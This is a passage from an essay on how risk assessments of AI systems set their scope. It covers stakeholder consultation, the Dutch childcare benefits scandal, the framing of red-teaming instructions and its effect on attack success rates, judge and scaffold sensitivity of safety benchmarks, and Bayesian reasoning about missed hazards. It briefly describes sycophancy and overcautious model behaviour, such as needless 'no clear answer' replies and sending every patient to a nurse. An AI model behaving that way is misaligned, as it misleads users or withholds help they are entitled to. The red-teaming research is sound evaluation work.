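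Simulated stakeholders also miss a lot. The practitioners wrote 244 risks, and only 108 of them (44%) matched any risk from the simulated networks or the simpler AI systems in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues used these matched risks to score the systems' novelty, so the scores can't show how well the systems find risks that no practitioner thought of, which is the ability a clinic would most want. Zhou and colleagues also warn that simulated members of marginalised groups may be caricatures, and that nobody should give a regulator the simulations' output in place of evidence from real people.

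A language model can also help while a team is brainstorming. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, compared teams with and without such help in ten workshops with 54 people. When the subject was a chatbot companion, the totals were:

| | With AI help | Without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 |
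| Precautions | 78 | 54 |

Only 16 of the 79 additional entries were risks. Participants with AI help also felt less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable using or recommending it (2.74 versus 1.97 on a five-point scale). The tool may have reassured people by helping them think of precautions, or by filling the board with benefits. Either way, a tool for finding risks made the product look more acceptable, which a safety team should know before adopting such a tool.

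The results were weaker for a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients, where teams listed 46 risks with help and 42 without. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people raised tended to concern society and the long term, while those the AI raised mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

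A form with a row for each stakeholder can still leave out affected people. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, asked 251 students and a language model to judge which harms would follow from five kinds of bias in AI for hiring and for diagnosing disease. A language model had proposed many stakeholders, but the researchers kept four for each use. For diagnosis, these were patients, marginalised patient groups, developers and the healthcare institution, so doctors, nurses and relatives had no row of their own.

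The answers also depended on the columns. Respondents could choose at most two harms from a list, and the researchers had removed harms to society as a whole because these are hard to trace to a particular technical decision. For marginalised patient groups, the list contained only harms of representation, such as stereotyping. Respondents therefore could not record that biased diagnosis could damage a group's health, although poorer health was the most common choice for individual patients under every kind of bias. These restrictions made the survey manageable, but a clinic that copied the finished table would miss the harms it omits.

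Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, started from what people complain about instead of a fixed list. They used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026 and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. These categories fully covered 13 of the 24 risks in an expert catalogue, partly covered eight and missed three, including AI welfare and the concentration of power. They also included harms that the catalogue lacked, such as unfair pay algorithms for gig workers and grief when a company shuts down an AI companion. Some posts came from people who had never chosen to use AI, such as patients worried that a medical professional had put their details into a chatbot.

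Reddit posts also leave people out. The site's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues' method gave no category to subjects that few people posted about. People who never learn that an AI answered their message can't complain about it. The labelling was also unreliable. In a check of 50 posts that the model had labelled as describing AI harms, about 30% didn't describe any. Such posts would still be a good source of extra rows for the clinic, as long as nobody uses the number of complaints to measure how much a group suffers.

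### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for many families. The tax office used a risk classification model to find incorrect claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes the model as scoring applications by their "risk of inaccuracy". This definition covers the state's loss from a wrongful payment but leaves out the harm to a family that the tax office wrongly accuses.

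Suppose the model flags 100 families who claim the benefit, of whom 30 were overpaid and 70 did nothing wrong. Officials recover €5,000 from each of the 30, for a total of €150,000. They also wrongly order ten of the innocent families to repay €10,000 each, which brings in another €100,000. An assessment that counts only wrongful payments will report €250,000 recovered. This treats the harm to the ten families as a success, so the programme looks better the more such mistakes officials make.

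In the real case, DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that Amnesty's researchers found "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" among the model's risk factors, which gave people without Dutch nationality higher scores. *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud and that the tax office ordered them to repay thousands of euros. That total includes families who came under suspicion in other ways, so it doesn't measure the harm done by the model alone.

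Much of the damage came from the law and the courts. The tax office read the rules so strictly that parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a small error or an unpaid part of their own contribution. When parents appealed, the Raad van State, the Netherlands' highest administrative court, sided with the tax office for years. According to Dutch broadcaster EO's account of a later inquiry, Parliament shares the blame because it passed the bad laws behind the harsh policy.

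The tax office should have deleted its records of people's second nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The data protection authority called this use of the data discriminatory and fined the tax office €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The tax office also kept a separate blacklist of about a quarter of a million possible fraudsters. An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could put someone on it, and NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that nobody could get off it.

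A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the way officials ran the benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law, as the Dutch government acknowledged in its response to a second inquiry. The second inquiry examined why this had happened. Its 2024 report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), concluded that in a hardened political climate, all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law.

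This conclusion makes it harder to blame the scandal on the first definition of risk. A broader definition might have led the tax office to count false accusations, for instance by reviewing a random sample of the families it had flagged. But information about the harm already existed. According to a speech marking the report's release, published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, there were warning signs and nobody acted on them. Parents had also taken their cases to court. Even with a count of false accusations, officials who wanted to be tough on fraud might have accepted the harm. The narrow definition made the families' losses easy to ignore, but the inquiries don't show that a better one would have protected them.

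### Whether consultation changes decisions

An obvious remedy is to consult affected people before deciding what to assess. The usual objections are that this costs too much, produces noise and lets organisations collect opinions they do not intend to use.

Including affected people can take a moderate amount of time. The 45 practitioners in Zhou and colleagues' data produced their 244 risks in workshops of an hour and three-quarters, or about 79 person-hours in total. The offshore HAZOP described earlier took about 700 person-hours. The 79 hours leave out recruitment and analysis, and AI practitioners are easier to bring together than patients who are ill, busy or wary of the clinic.

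The raters in the Farsight study agreed so little, even though all had experience with responsible AI, that noise is a reasonable worry. When one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. Adding people will add disagreement, but some of it may be informative. If the nurse thinks she will often miss an alert and the software developer thinks she rarely will, finding out why they differ is more useful than averaging their scores.

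The charge of tokenism has the most evidence. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared 56 guidance documents with what 130 AI practitioners reported in a survey and ten described in interviews. The documents recommend involving stakeholders for reasons that include sharing power, anticipating risks and allowing public scrutiny, but companies did it mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with rules. That gives them little reason to consult anyone who neither buys the product nor has legal protection. Most of the survey's participants came from an online panel that couldn't select AI practitioners directly, so the survey's findings may not represent the industry.

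Kallina and colleagues also cite a review of 80 research articles about software projects that involved outside stakeholders. Most of the projects gave these people no power over the core objectives. In another study they cite, practitioners chosen because they favoured public participation still rarely saw it in their workplaces, and often blamed a lack of time and money. This research suggests that people who are consulted seldom get a chance to change the main decision. It doesn't show how much would change if they had real influence.

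The clinic could make the consultation meaningful by deciding in advance what the answers can change. It might promise that every harm the nurse or a relative names will get its own line and a person responsible for it, and let the nurse set the maximum number of messages she receives per shift. To find people it has overlooked, it could put Zhou and colleagues' question to real people by asking everyone it consults who else the assistant affects. The receptionist answers the phone, so she would probably mention the patients who only call.

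## Instructions and test conditions in AI evaluations

Once the clinic's form has a line for patients who only phone, someone still has to turn that line into a test. AI developers often test for harm by red-teaming, deliberately probing an AI system to bring out harmful behaviour before others do. Whoever writes the red-teamers' instructions makes another scoping decision. The clinic might tell them to "get the assistant to give wrong medical advice" or to "find anything that worries you". A red-teamer given the first instruction has no reason to write to the assistant every night, as the lonely patient does.

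### What red-teamers are told

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. They found thirteen dimensions on which instructions vary:

- The task: how narrowly the instructions name a harm, how long they are, whether they include examples and whether they define harm.
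- The red-teamers and the system: what expertise they need, which system they test and how they reach it, and what they may not do.
- The work: each red-teamer's role, how someone evaluates the results, and the format for reporting them.
- The conditions: limits on time or attempts, whether everyone works at once, and the incentives.

Red-teaming instructions can be a single line or more than 500 words, and an exercise can last 30 minutes or two weeks. Two teams that supposedly test the same system for the same type of harm may therefore have been asked to do very different things. Readers often can't check this, because some organisations withhold their instructions to prevent misuse and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

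### Forty-five versions of the same task

To measure the effect of instructions, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used a language model to rewrite each set at three levels of specificity, targeting physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, which includes the loss of intellectual property. For physical harm, the low level mentioned only "physical harm", the medium level mentioned loss of life, and the high level added one particular way of causing it.

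Five templates, three harms and three levels make 45 instruction sets. The same language model then played the red-teamer, producing 100 attempts from each set for use against five target models, or 22,500 attempts in total. After technical failures, 20,812 valid results remained. Another model scored every response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded:

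| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity of the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |

The dip at medium specificity comes partly from averaging across domains. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 18.9% to 15.3% for autonomy, and from 14.6% to 13.1% to 12.5% for physical harm. It recovered only for psychological harm, where it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm makes well-guarded models refuse, and that a narrow target in the autonomy domain leaves the red-teamer less to explore. They also suggest that an example provides a pattern to imitate, while a definition may prompt a refusal. These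 explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

Simple averages can also mislead because the features overlap. If most long instructions came from one organisation, for example, an apparent effect of length could be due to another feature of that organisation's text. Feffer and colleagues therefore used a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each feature while accounting for differences in baseline success rate between target models, harm domains and templates. All four features had statistically significant effects.

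The spread between the baselines shows how much each choice matters. Feffer and colleagues express this spread in odds (successes divided by failures). A typical change of harm domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

### Whether coverage is a design decision

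Because the harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the model under test, Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". This must be partly true, because an exercise in which no one looks for delayed care can't show that it is absent. But the experiment measured how often attempts succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they uncovered, so it doesn't show whether a red-teamer looking for physical harm would also have found psychological harm. The success rate for physical harm could also have been lower because developers had trained the models hardest against it.

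How much instructions matter relative to the target model also depends on which models are studied. All five original models came from only two families, Mistral and GLM. When Feffer and colleagues added a proprietary frontier model with much stronger defences, a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 5.7 instead of 1.31, enough to raise a 17% success rate to about 54%. The instructions still shifted results in the same directions, although length made no clear difference on the frontier model alone. Instructions therefore seem to matter about as much as the choice between similar models, but far less than the choice between a weakly and a strongly protected one.

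The four features explained only about 6% of the variation in results, or 10% together with the harm domain, template and target model. These figures understate the effects for anyone reading a report, because they describe single attempts, whose outcomes are largely unpredictable. Developers publish the success rate, and a feature that barely helps predict one attempt can still change that rate. The presence or absence of examples accounted for only about 1% of the variation between single attempts, yet the success rate with examples was one and a half times the rate without.

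The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. The experimenters assigned the harm and its specificity, but the template determined whether the instructions included examples or definitions. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute templates had examples, and only the Meta and AI Security Institute templates had definitions. Each comparison is therefore between two organisations' instructions and three others', which differed in many ways. When the frontier model wrote the attempts, neither feature had a statistically clear effect until Feffer and colleagues removed the separate baseline for each template. They reasonably attribute this to the overlap between features and templates, but that overlap also means five templates are too few to distinguish their effects. This result is not a good reason for the clinic to delete its definition of harm.

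Specificity has a similar but smaller problem. Moving from "physical harm" to "loss of life" makes the harm more serious as well as more specific, and the experiment used only one such sequence for each domain.

No humans took part in the experiment, although all five templates were originally for human red-teamers. A human red-teamer, such as a nurse, might ignore a narrow instruction after noticing something worse, or might follow it more faithfully than a model would. Students who designed a health app responded to a change from "might" to "shall", so wording can affect people. But nobody has measured the effect in human red-teaming with a comparable experiment.

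A success rate gives every success the same weight, so it doesn't measure risk. If 20% of the clinic's attempts produce a rude reply and 1% produce a fatal dose, the second result is clearly worse despite its lower rate. A higher rate can also reflect better testing. When new instructions bring out more harm from an unchanged model, the red-teamers have become better at finding its faults, but the model hasn't become more dangerous.

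### Instructions for the judge

The judge that scores the responses needs instructions too. Feffer and colleagues used one judge throughout and acknowledge that another could have produced completely different rates.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much safety benchmark results depend on the scorer. They took five benchmarks, all with harm categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies, and scored 13 models' responses to each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer rated 97% of responses unsafe. The other four rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counted almost any answer as unsafe, while the scorer with the strictest evidence standard required specific harmful details.

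Across the study, a model's unsafe rate typically varied by 15.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) between scorers and by 9.9 points between sets of prompts. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank whatever the method, but one mid-ranked model moved across nine positions. Privacy rankings depended more on the particular benchmark than on its being a test of privacy. A clinic choosing between two ordinary models by "privacy score" could easily get the opposite answer from another benchmark.

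Rewording a model judge's instructions can change its verdicts, even when the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 model judges on 880 items, using two equivalent instructions. After accounting for judges' inconsistency on identical prompts, it found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and by enough to matter in practice on two of them. In a much smaller test of ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that equivalent wording changed a judge's most common verdict over 20 trials on several questions.

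Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, studied a judgment closer to a safety review. Four language models rated eight plans for defending a computer network, on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("excellent"), in 27 combinations of attack scenario and budget. One plan was the best according to a mathematical model of the attack, and another was deliberately poor. When the plans had neutral names such as "defender A", the best plan averaged 4.82 and the poor one 1.76.

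The researchers then labelled the poor plan "optimal defender" without changing anything in it, and its average rose to 3.44. They repeated the test with two other versions of the task. In one, they no longer asked the models to judge how far a plan reduced risk, and asked instead about its strengths and weaknesses, including cost and coverage. In the other, they also replaced the verbal ratings with numerical scores:

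| Task | Poor plan labelled "optimal" | Best plan with a neutral name | Poor plan scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction, verbal ratings | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% of cases |
| Strengths and weaknesses, verbal ratings | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| Strengths and weaknesses, numerical scores | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

A label can be legitimate evidence, like a colleague's considered estimate, but these judges could see the whole plan, and the label influenced them most when the task was vaguest. Malacaria and Zhang stress that the best plan is best only under the assumptions of the mathematical model. This doesn't affect the main result, because the poor plan was identical under both names.

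Leaving out information had an even clearer effect. One of the eight plans bought the controls with the highest effectiveness ratings, wherever they were in the network. When the judges could see how an attack would move through the network, but not the names of the controls, they gave this plan 3.77 and the best plan 4.77. When they could not see the attack's path, they gave it 5.42 and the best plan 4.31. Similarly, if the clinic showed a judge only the assistant's replies, the judge could assess whether the advice was accurate, but not whether the patient should have been in the nurse's queue.

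### Answer formats and surrounding software

Test conditions can change a safety score even when the question stays the same. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models from February 2026 in 60,112 scored evaluations. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and whether models refuse the right requests. A smaller experiment gave five of the models 220 matched questions in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended:

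| Share of safe or correct answers | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format even changed which model looked safer on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus scored higher when the models answered in their own words (75.0% to 60.0%). A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences between formats combine the effects of format and scoring. They are therefore a poor estimate of how the models' behaviour changes, and they don't show that models behave more safely in open conversation. They are still a fair estimate of how much two evaluators' results could differ.

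Developers also place models inside scaffolds, software that organises the models' work. Gringras compared direct use with three scaffolds. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another added a critic to review its answer. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, split the task into parts, worked on them separately and combined the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

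Part of that loss came from the test itself. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so the model worked on the parts without seeing the possible answers. When Gringras put the options back in a follow-up with 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. The repair also changed the prompts in other ways, so the recovered share doesn't measure the effect of the missing options alone.

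The effects behind these averages varied widely. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who tested only one of these models would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. Still, the scaffold explained 0.5% of the overall variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. On average, the choice of what to measure seems to matter much more than the software around the model.

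Emphasising a hazard can also cause new mistakes. Gringras varied how strongly the scaffold's instructions told models to check for bias. The strongest version reduced all six models' accuracy on the bias benchmark by 2.3 to 22.0 points compared with no such instruction. Models became more likely to say that a question had no clear answer, even when the passage contained one. Similarly, an assistant with strict orders to avoid wrong medical advice might send every patient to the nurse, which would look safe in a test of accuracy but make urgent messages harder for her to find.

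### Testing more than one framing

The easiest remedy is to publish the instructions. Where the exact text could help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the instructions along their thirteen dimensions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend also publishing the full scoring method, including the judge, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. Disclosure lets other people notice a missing hazard, though it doesn't find one by itself. If the clinic's nurse reads that the red-teamers looked only for wrong medical advice, she can point out that nobody tested for delays.

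Running several versions of the instructions addresses the problem more directly. No level of specificity worked best for all three harms in Feffer and colleagues' experiment, so a single version is likely to suit some harms better than others. Rewriting the instructions takes very little work, but comparing the results can take many attempts. An evaluator would need about 4,600 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 18.3% and 16.1%, and about 430 for the difference between 21.7% and 14.4%. With only 100 attempts each, the clinic should use different versions to find more problems rather than to learn which wording is better.

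The team should choose its test versions and scoring method before seeing any results, and report the results for every version. Otherwise it could run five versions and publish only the one with the lowest success rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that laws requiring evaluations often leave developers considerable freedom over the prompts, scorers and thresholds behind their safety claims.

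For model judges, Malacaria and Zhang recommend neutral names, standard prompts and verbal or comparative ratings. They also recommend a panel of several models, which can average out individual quirks. But a panel helps less against a bias its members share, and all four of Malacaria and Zhang's judges sometimes rated the mislabelled poor plan above the best one.

Red-teamers should also spend some time testing without being told which harm to look for. Feffer and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much this would find, because even its broadest instructions named a domain. The reason to do it is that a red-teamer with a list of harms is likely to look mainly for those. The scoring must also allow for harms nobody named. If a red-teamer chats with the assistant for ten nights and comes to rely on it, a judge who asks only whether the medical advice was wrong will record ten failed attempts.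 The clinic could set aside a fifth of its testing hours for this kind of search and have the nurse read the conversations without a scoring form.

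## Why later evidence can leave a scope uncorrected

Even if the clinic sets aside a fifth of its testing hours for an open search, the rest still go to the hazards on its list. That testing can be excellent without telling the team anything about hazards it never listed. A simple sum shows why. If p is how often a hazard causes harm in a year and s is the average severity of that harm, then

total risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ) + U

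where U is the expected harm from everything that isn't on the list.

Suppose the only listed hazard is wrong medical advice. Doctors grade 500 replies and find errors in 4% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 5.7%. If they grade 5,000 replies and find the same error rate, the interval narrows to about 3.5% to 4.5%. The larger sample gives them a much better estimate of p₁ but no new information about U. If wrong advice causes 10 units of harm a year and delayed care, which is not listed, causes 30, a precise report of "10 units" understates the total by a factor of four.

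### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to allow for what an assessment may have missed. They point out that when a report gives the probability of a disaster, it really gives the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

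In the paper's example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

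When a report gives an extremely low figure for a risk, a flaw in the report is more likely to mean that the risk is understated than overstated, because nearly any other figure is higher.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in theory, model and calculation. A missing hazard is usually an error in the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

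Suppose the clinic's assessment puts the chance of a death within a year at 1 in 10,000. The team thinks there is a 5% chance that its scope missed something important, which would make the chance of a death 2%. The formula gives 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 1 in 900, 11 times the original figure. The correction matters much less when the estimate is already high. If the assessment put the chance of a minor injury at 10%, and a missed hazard would raise it to 12%, the same 5% chance of a miss would bring the corrected figure to 10.1%.

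The method's weakness is that somebody has to guess the 5% and the 2%. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has a good idea of the probability of disaster if the argument fails, so they work backwards from the risk people would accept. If the clinic would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of a death, it has to believe that, even if the scope missed something, the chance of a death would be below about 1.8%. The team can then ask what reason it has to believe that.

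### Permanent and slow correction

Bayes' rule describes how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with probabilities written as odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a possibility is true than if it is false. Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, that the assistant often delays care, and each report from a patient's family is five times more likely if it does. After three independent reports, the odds are 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%.

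| Starting probability | 1 report | 2 reports | 3 reports | 6 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 61% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 20% | 56% | 99% |
| 1%, but every test is about something else | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, because updating multiplies the probability, and any number multiplied by zero is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths, which he called Cromwell's rule. Few assessors would give delayed care a probability of zero, but Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, point out that leaving a possibility out of the calculation has the same effect.

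Even a very low starting probability takes little extra evidence to overcome. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 is about a hundred times more sceptical than someone who starts at 1%, but needs only three more reports to reach a similar conclusion.

The last row is the worrying one, because doctors who grade replies for accuracy will get the same results whether or not reassured patients stay at home too long. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and grading another 5,000 replies won't show whether patients are delaying care. Teams that receive the right reports will change their minds even if they start out sceptical, and being open-minded doesn't help a team that never receives them. A scope therefore persists mainly when it determines which evidence people gather.

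This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment, and it assumes that people respond to evidence as Bayes' rule requires, which they don't always do. Ord and colleagues mention that scientists counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 for more than 30 years, even though anyone who checked was looking at the right thing.

The reports also have to be independent. If three relatives complain about the same patient, the team has learned of only one case, and the probability should rise to about 5%, not 56%. A narrow complaint form can also weaken genuine reports. If the clinic's form asks only "Was the advice wrong?", a daughter whose father waited too long may truthfully tick "no".

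The clinic could instead look for delays directly. Suppose the problem, if real, affects 5% of the patients the assistant reassures. If a nurse phoned 60 of them, the chance of finding no case would still be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore lower the probability of a problem from 1% to about 0.05%. The team would learn more about delayed care from an afternoon or two of phone calls than from any amount of grading.

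### Possibilities nobody has listed

The team can phone patients about delayed care only if someone has thought of that possibility. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about how to reason when the list of possibilities may be incomplete. One option is to add a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of the above".

In a debate published in 1962, the statistician Leonard Savage said that a list of hypotheses can always be completed by adding "something else", and that this works as long as one honestly believes "something else" is improbable. Barnard's reply, reprinted with the debate in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), was to ask how likely a penny is to land heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can say, so the result of a toss can't raise or lower the probability of "something else" by any definite amount. The clinic's "other harms" box has the same problem, because nobody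 knows how many complaints to expect from an unspecified harm. Savage's condition is also hard to meet, since people give residual categories too little weight.

Savage gave an example of how a question can hide possibilities. "What is the melting point of californium?" seems to allow for every answer, but the metal might turn straight to gas without melting. Similarly, "What share of replies contain wrong advice?" allows for any percentage, but not for harm from correct replies.

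The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including a catch-all without assigning it a probability. Another philosopher, John Earman, considered treating it as a reserve of probability from which each new theory takes a share. But he worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares, and that this describes scientific revolutions poorly. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop Shimony's idea. On their account, people can compare the listed hypotheses with each other but can't say how probable any of them is overall. The clinic could say that wrong advice is more likely than a privacy breach to cause the next incident, but not that it has a 60% chance of causing it.

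Their main example shows how such comparisons can mislead. A food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. This result is more than three million times more likely in a careless kitchen, so if those are the only possibilities, she should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 visits, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. If she gives contamination a prior probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between the two kitchens, the results raise its probability to about 98%.

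The inspector thought of a new explanation because her results fitted both of the old ones badly. A clinic that tests only for accuracy may never get such a warning, because "the replies are accurate" fully explains its results.

P. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, draws a more pessimistic lesson from history. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, explains that Stanford criticizes eliminative inference, in which scientists rule out every rival they can think of and accept the theory that is left. This fails if they haven't thought of a serious rival. Darwin, for example, didn't consider that parents and children might resemble each other because the same hereditary material shapes both. Stanford concludes that people should use fundamental scientific theories without literally believing them.

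Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith reply that a scientific community can think of alternatives that individuals miss. Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford's sample is biased because it consists of theories that scientists later replaced. Such cases can't show how often a theory has no serious rival left to discover. Chakravartty (2016) argues that a more selective realism, on which we believe only some parts of a theory, may escape the problem. Stanford's answer to selective views is that nobody can tell in advance which parts will survive.

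"We checked for every danger we could think of, so the assistant is safe" is also an eliminative inference. Stanford's argument is a reason to doubt it, but doesn't show how many dangers were missed. The reply about communities is less reassuring for the clinic than for science, because a small team with a launch date doesn't have as many people or decades to search for what it missed. Being selective about which conclusions to trust works better here, because the clinic can trust its estimate of accuracy while doubting the conclusion that the assistant is safe.

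### Becoming aware of a new hazard

When a team thinks of a new hazard, it has to decide how to revise its old estimates. Karni and Vierø, in *Reverse Bayesianism*, and the philosopher Richard Bradley recommend keeping the old probabilities in the same proportions. Suppose the team thinks the next serious incident has a 75% chance of being wrong advice and a 25% chance of being a privacy breach. It then thinks of delayed care and gives it a 40% chance, a figure the rule doesn't determine. The other two should shrink to 45% and 15%, so that wrong advice is still three times as likely as a breach.

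Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, show that the rule fails when the new possibility is itself relevant to the old comparison. In one example, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. A friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had never considered. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. The clinic's team might realise that many messages come from relatives. This adds new hazards, but it also makes a privacy breach more likely relative to wrong advice, so the old ratio of three to one should change.

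The practical advice is to reconsider the old ratings whenever a hazard is added to the list. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes first revising the set of possibilities and then extending the probabilities to it.

People can also prepare for surprises before they happen. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson accept adding a catch-all to a list of possibilities, to stand for surprises that a person expects but can't describe. They doubt that a catch-all for everything else makes sense, because nobody can survey all the possibilities it would have to cover. They apply the more modest version to cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might prefer to do this under every outcome she can list, but still decide against it because she fears others she can't foresee.

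They also propose a principle called Awareness Reflection. If people can predict how confident they will be once they know about more possibilities, and would trust that later judgment, they should adopt the average of those predictions now. Suppose the team thinks it is equally likely to put the risk of serious harm at 4% or at 10% after a pilot. It should then put the risk at 7% today. But the principle doesn't restrict the predictions themselves, so a team that expects no surprises can follow it perfectly and stay overconfident.

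### Estimating what two lists missed

Unlike these approaches, capture-recapture can estimate how many hazards the clinic has missed, provided two teams search independently. Biologists use the method to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards. If its 15 are half of the total, the total is 30:

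estimated total = (first list × second list) / hazards on both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10, or 25 different hazards, so about 5 remain unlisted.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried this on a real project. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each kept its own list of hazards. Independent safety auditors compared the lists twice:

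| | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 11.5 | 0.9 |

The comparison was useful even without the estimate. One contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, and the ministry told the winner about some of its possible omissions. But the estimated total fell by about 20 hazards between the two comparisons, which is odd if both estimates were for similar equipment. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' work had matured. Another possible reason is that different auditors matched the lists each time, and matching takes judgment. For example, one contractor listed stressful conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, while the other wrote only "human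 error".

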